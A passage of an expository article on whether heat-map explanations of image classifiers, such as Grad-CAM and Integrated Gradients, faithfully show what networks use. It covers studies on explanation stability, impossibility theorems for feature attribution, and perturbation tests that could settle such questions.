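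If a heat map is known to be faithful, its overlap with the objects can also help to evaluate the classifier. Draelos and Carin use HiResCAM this way on their own networks, for which it is exact at the last feature maps. Its outlines had an average intersection over union of about 29% with the objects, and they infer that the networks were making some use of backgrounds and related objects.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because intersection over union is also low when a network uses only a small part of the object. A map that covers exactly a quarter of a dog and nothing else has an intersection over union of 25%. Draelos and Carin themselves note that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts. The share of positive heat that falls outside the object would better distinguish the two explanations, although enlarging a coarse grid can also spread some heat beyond the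 object's edge.

### From similar behaviour to similar reasons

Agreement between maps for one network does not show whether another network, or a person, would use the same evidence. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They kept the weights of six pretrained networks fixed and trained a small set of extra layers for each on 25 people's ratings of 1,367 pictures. They repeated this training ten times per network, with different starting weights and data splits.

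The table's third column shows the correlation with the authenticity ratings after controlling for people's ratings of image quality. The fourth shows the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps from the ten versions of the same network.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | After removing quality | Grad-CAM agreement between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
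| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Barlow Twins is a network trained without labels to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly. The human ratings are noisy, so no model could be expected to correlate with them above about 0.82.

Grad-CAM maps from different networks agreed only weakly to moderately. Maps made by masking squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels had average correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. The networks had broadly similar accuracy, but their maps highlighted different parts of the pictures. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about what people look at when they judge authenticity.

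The VGG results also show that a map can be stable even when the network relies on something other than the property it is meant to predict. The VGG models' Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable, but after accounting for image quality, the models' predictions had almost no relation to authenticity. Quality and authenticity ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict one fairly well by tracking the other.

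The high stability is less impressive because every version of a network had the same fixed feature maps, from which Grad-CAM builds its spatial pattern. Retraining could change only how the later layers weighted those maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their measure reflects the stability of the added layers, not of the networks as a whole.

The weak agreement between networks also has several possible causes. Masking squares as small as 3 pixels can give noisy maps, which lowers correlations even when two networks use the same evidence. The networks also didn't behave identically. Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single type of network on the same held-out pictures, and averaging helps only when predictions differ. Some of the differences between maps may therefore reflect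 differences in behaviour.

Two networks could make identical predictions on every available picture for different reasons. Suppose a dog's left and right ears are either both visible or both hidden in every picture. One network could use only the left ear and another only the right. Their outputs would match on all the pictures, but correct heat maps for the two networks wouldn't overlap.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated and equally good models differ. In the example of the two ears, a single ranking for both networks that places one ear above the other must be wrong about one of the networks. A researcher can avoid the contradiction by reporting a separate map for each network or by ranking the two ears as tied.

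### What disagreement would establish

When two maps disagree, it is natural to ask which one is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that this question often has no answer, because the methods have made different choices about what to measure. It identifies five such choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference input to compare with
- which path to follow from the reference to the picture
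- which changed inputs to try
- how to divide a quantity as it passes backwards through the network

In the product function, changing only the baseline moved all the credit to the second input. Both attributions are correct for their baselines. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input can explain the change in the output.

A mathematical result makes the gap between contribution and sensitivity more precise. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from a feature's contribution how the output would respond to nearby changes in that feature. For instance, would raising the feature a little raise the output or lower it? They prove that the user can't do better than guessing under four conditions:

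- **The method is complete.** The contributions add up to the output minus its average over the baseline inputs.
- **The method is linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.
- **The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood.** Some baseline values of the feature lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, but within an interval of possible values around it.
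- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must include enough functions that behave in a given way near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large networks of rectified linear units meet this condition.

A function of one input shows why the result holds. Here, completeness means that the input's contribution equals the output minus the output at the baseline. All three functions below equal 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2.

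| Function | Contribution at x = 2 | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x up to 1, then constant | 1 | 0 |
| 2x up to 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

A user who sees only the contribution of 1 can't tell whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient shows which. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove the converse, that models with different contributions can respond identically to small changes in the input.

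This kind of mistake occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took contributions close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. But changing a feature can change the output even when its contribution is zero.

The theorem is about the worst performance of a user's rule over all models in the class, so it doesn't prove that contributions are uninformative for a typical trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in theory for random polynomial models and in experiments for models trained on eight standard datasets. They exempt linear models and questions about infinitesimal changes, which the gradient answers exactly.

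Of the four methods compared here, the theorem covers Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad aren't complete, and neither is Grad-CAM in general. CAM's values add up to the class score apart from a constant, but that score is a linear function of the network's last feature maps, so the exception for linear models applies to CAM at that layer.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the result as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The original theorem is narrower. It concerns what complete and linear methods can reveal about nearby changes, and it doesn't require any two methods to disagree.

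*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. To address it, the paper proposes assigning values to groups of features instead of individual ones. In the product function, separate values for x₁ and x₂ can't predict the effect of every removal, but we can predict these effects by giving the pair a single value of 1, which is lost when either input is removed.

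### Evidence that could settle these questions

A researcher can test whether a region affects the output by changing the region and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly which question matters, then answering it with many such runs. For example, suppose a researcher makes 59 independent random changes to a region and none noticeably changes the score. If at least 5% of possible changes had a noticeable effect, the chance of this result would be below 5%.

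Removing one position at a time isn't enough when features interact or duplicate each other. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 positions but 1,176 pairs, so an activation map and a sensitivity map can help by suggesting which groups to test first. The changes also need to be realistic. Innani and colleagues warn that covering part of a tissue slide with a solid colour creates something that isn't tissue.

To test for class-specific evidence, the researcher should record the difference between the two class scores before and after the change. In the shark example, removing the fin lowers both scores by 6, so the difference stays at 1. Removing the stripes lowers the difference from 1 to 0.

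Researchers can test a heat map method by building the network or the pictures so that only certain regions can affect the output, as in the experiments with a region the classifier couldn't use. One clear failure disproves the general claim that the method highlights only what the model used. A success is harder to generalise, because an ordinary network may combine features in ways the test network doesn't.

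Draelos and Carin go further and say that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a given type of network. That is reasonable for a claim about every possible picture, but too strict for a claim about one picture, where changing the region can provide direct evidence. Even their proof for HiResCAM goes only as far back as the last feature maps, so we would still have to change pixels to find out which parts of the picture those features depended on.

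A researcher can test whether two networks rely on the same cues by making the same changes to the same pictures and comparing how the outputs respond. Pictures that separate cues which normally occur together are especially useful. A picture of a dog with only its left ear visible would distinguish the two networks in the earlier example, even though their predictions match on ordinary pictures.

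People can also rate altered pictures, but Re Depaolini and Hasson caution that researchers who mask parts of a picture, or ask people to mark the authentic parts, are assuming that the relevant cue is in a particular place. If people judge authenticity by whether the lighting is consistent across the whole scene, no single highlighted region can represent that cue.
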